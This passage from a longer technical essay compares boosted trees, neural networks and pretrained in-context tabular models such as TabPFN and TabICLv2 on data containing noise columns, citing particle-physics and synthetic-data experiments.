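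The score is the share of new-particle collisions the classifier keeps, divided by the square root of the share of background it keeps. For example, keeping 30 per cent of the new-particle collisions and 0.04 per cent of the background gives 0.3/0.02, or 15. With four useful inputs, boosted trees reached a best score of 15, and a network with three hidden layers did somewhat worse. Adding five columns of Gaussian noise reduced the network's best score to below 4. With 50 noise columns, the boosted trees still did much better than chance.

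The least-squares formula helps explain why so few noise columns did so much harm. The excess risk they add depends on the noise in the target, the number of columns and the number of rows, but not on the strength of the signal. An increase in risk that is negligible compared with a strong signal can therefore be larger than a weak signal. In this problem, the number of signal events indicated the difficulty better than the number of rows did.

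The network's regularisation consisted of early stopping and averaging over 50 training runs, so the experiment does not test dropout or LASSO. It is still relevant to the idea that dropout works as a form of model averaging that takes little compute. Finke and colleagues found that when noise columns were present, averaging helped the boosted trees a great deal but the networks much less. Separately trained networks can avoid fitting the same chance patterns only if they respond differently to the data, and these networks all trained on nearly the same collisions.

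Adding useful measurements also hurt the network. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers added six ratios that describe the internal structure of the particle jets, while the boosted trees improved.

### Pretrained tabular models

Boosted trees no longer lead the main benchmarks for tabular data. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that networks trained from scratch can now match or beat them on tables with up to 100,000 rows. The best results come from pretrained models. Without tuning, TabICLv2 beat heavily tuned boosted trees on both TabArena (51 datasets) and TALENT (300 datasets). It also beat a tuned version of TabPFN, the model that began this line of work.

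These models learn how to make predictions from a table before they see the modeller's data:

1. A program generates an artificial table from a random network of causes and effects, and chooses one column as the target.
2. The model receives the table with some of the targets hidden and predicts them.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the hidden targets more probable, and the process repeats with a new table. TabICLv2 trained on about 35 million of them.
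4. The modeller supplies a real table, and the model predicts the missing targets directly. Its weights do not change.

This training makes the model approximate the Bayesian predictive average described earlier. Here the prior is the program that generates the tables, and it can include many columns that have no effect on the target. The Gaussian prior behind dropout treats all inputs alike, but a pretrained model can learn that useless columns are common and how to recognise them. The pretrained model processes columns separately before combining them, so it is not rotationally invariant either.

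Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on generated classification tables with 1,500 training rows and two informative inputs. They added random columns to raise the total number of inputs from 4 to 512. The area under the ROC curve stayed high throughout, and was 0.974 with six random columns. The two informative inputs always received more attention than any other column.

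In another test, they kept 512 inputs but replaced up to 128 of the random columns with nonlinear functions of the two informative ones. Predictions stayed accurate, but the new columns sometimes received more attention than one of those two. The model could therefore predict well even when its attention did not identify the inputs that generated the target.

All these tests used synthetic data, and TabPFN was also trained on synthetic tables, so real tables may be harder. The task may also have been fairly easy, because an area of 0.974 implies a strong signal, and with 1,500 rows the largest chance correlation among 512 noise columns is only about 0.09. Hu and Ghelichi did not compare TabPFN with LASSO or boosted trees, which might also have found the two inputs.

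Very wide tables remain a problem. Habib, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) report in *GOTabPFN* that the recent TabPFN-2.5 is meant for up to roughly 2,000 inputs, far fewer than the 20,000 genes in a typical expression study. They add that LASSO or a simple network can beat more advanced models when inputs greatly outnumber examples. Their method places similar columns next to each other, compresses each group of neighbours into one number and passes these numbers to TabPFN-2.5. The compression uses principal component analysis, which depends only on how the inputs vary and not on the target, so it can compress noise columns as readily as informative ones.
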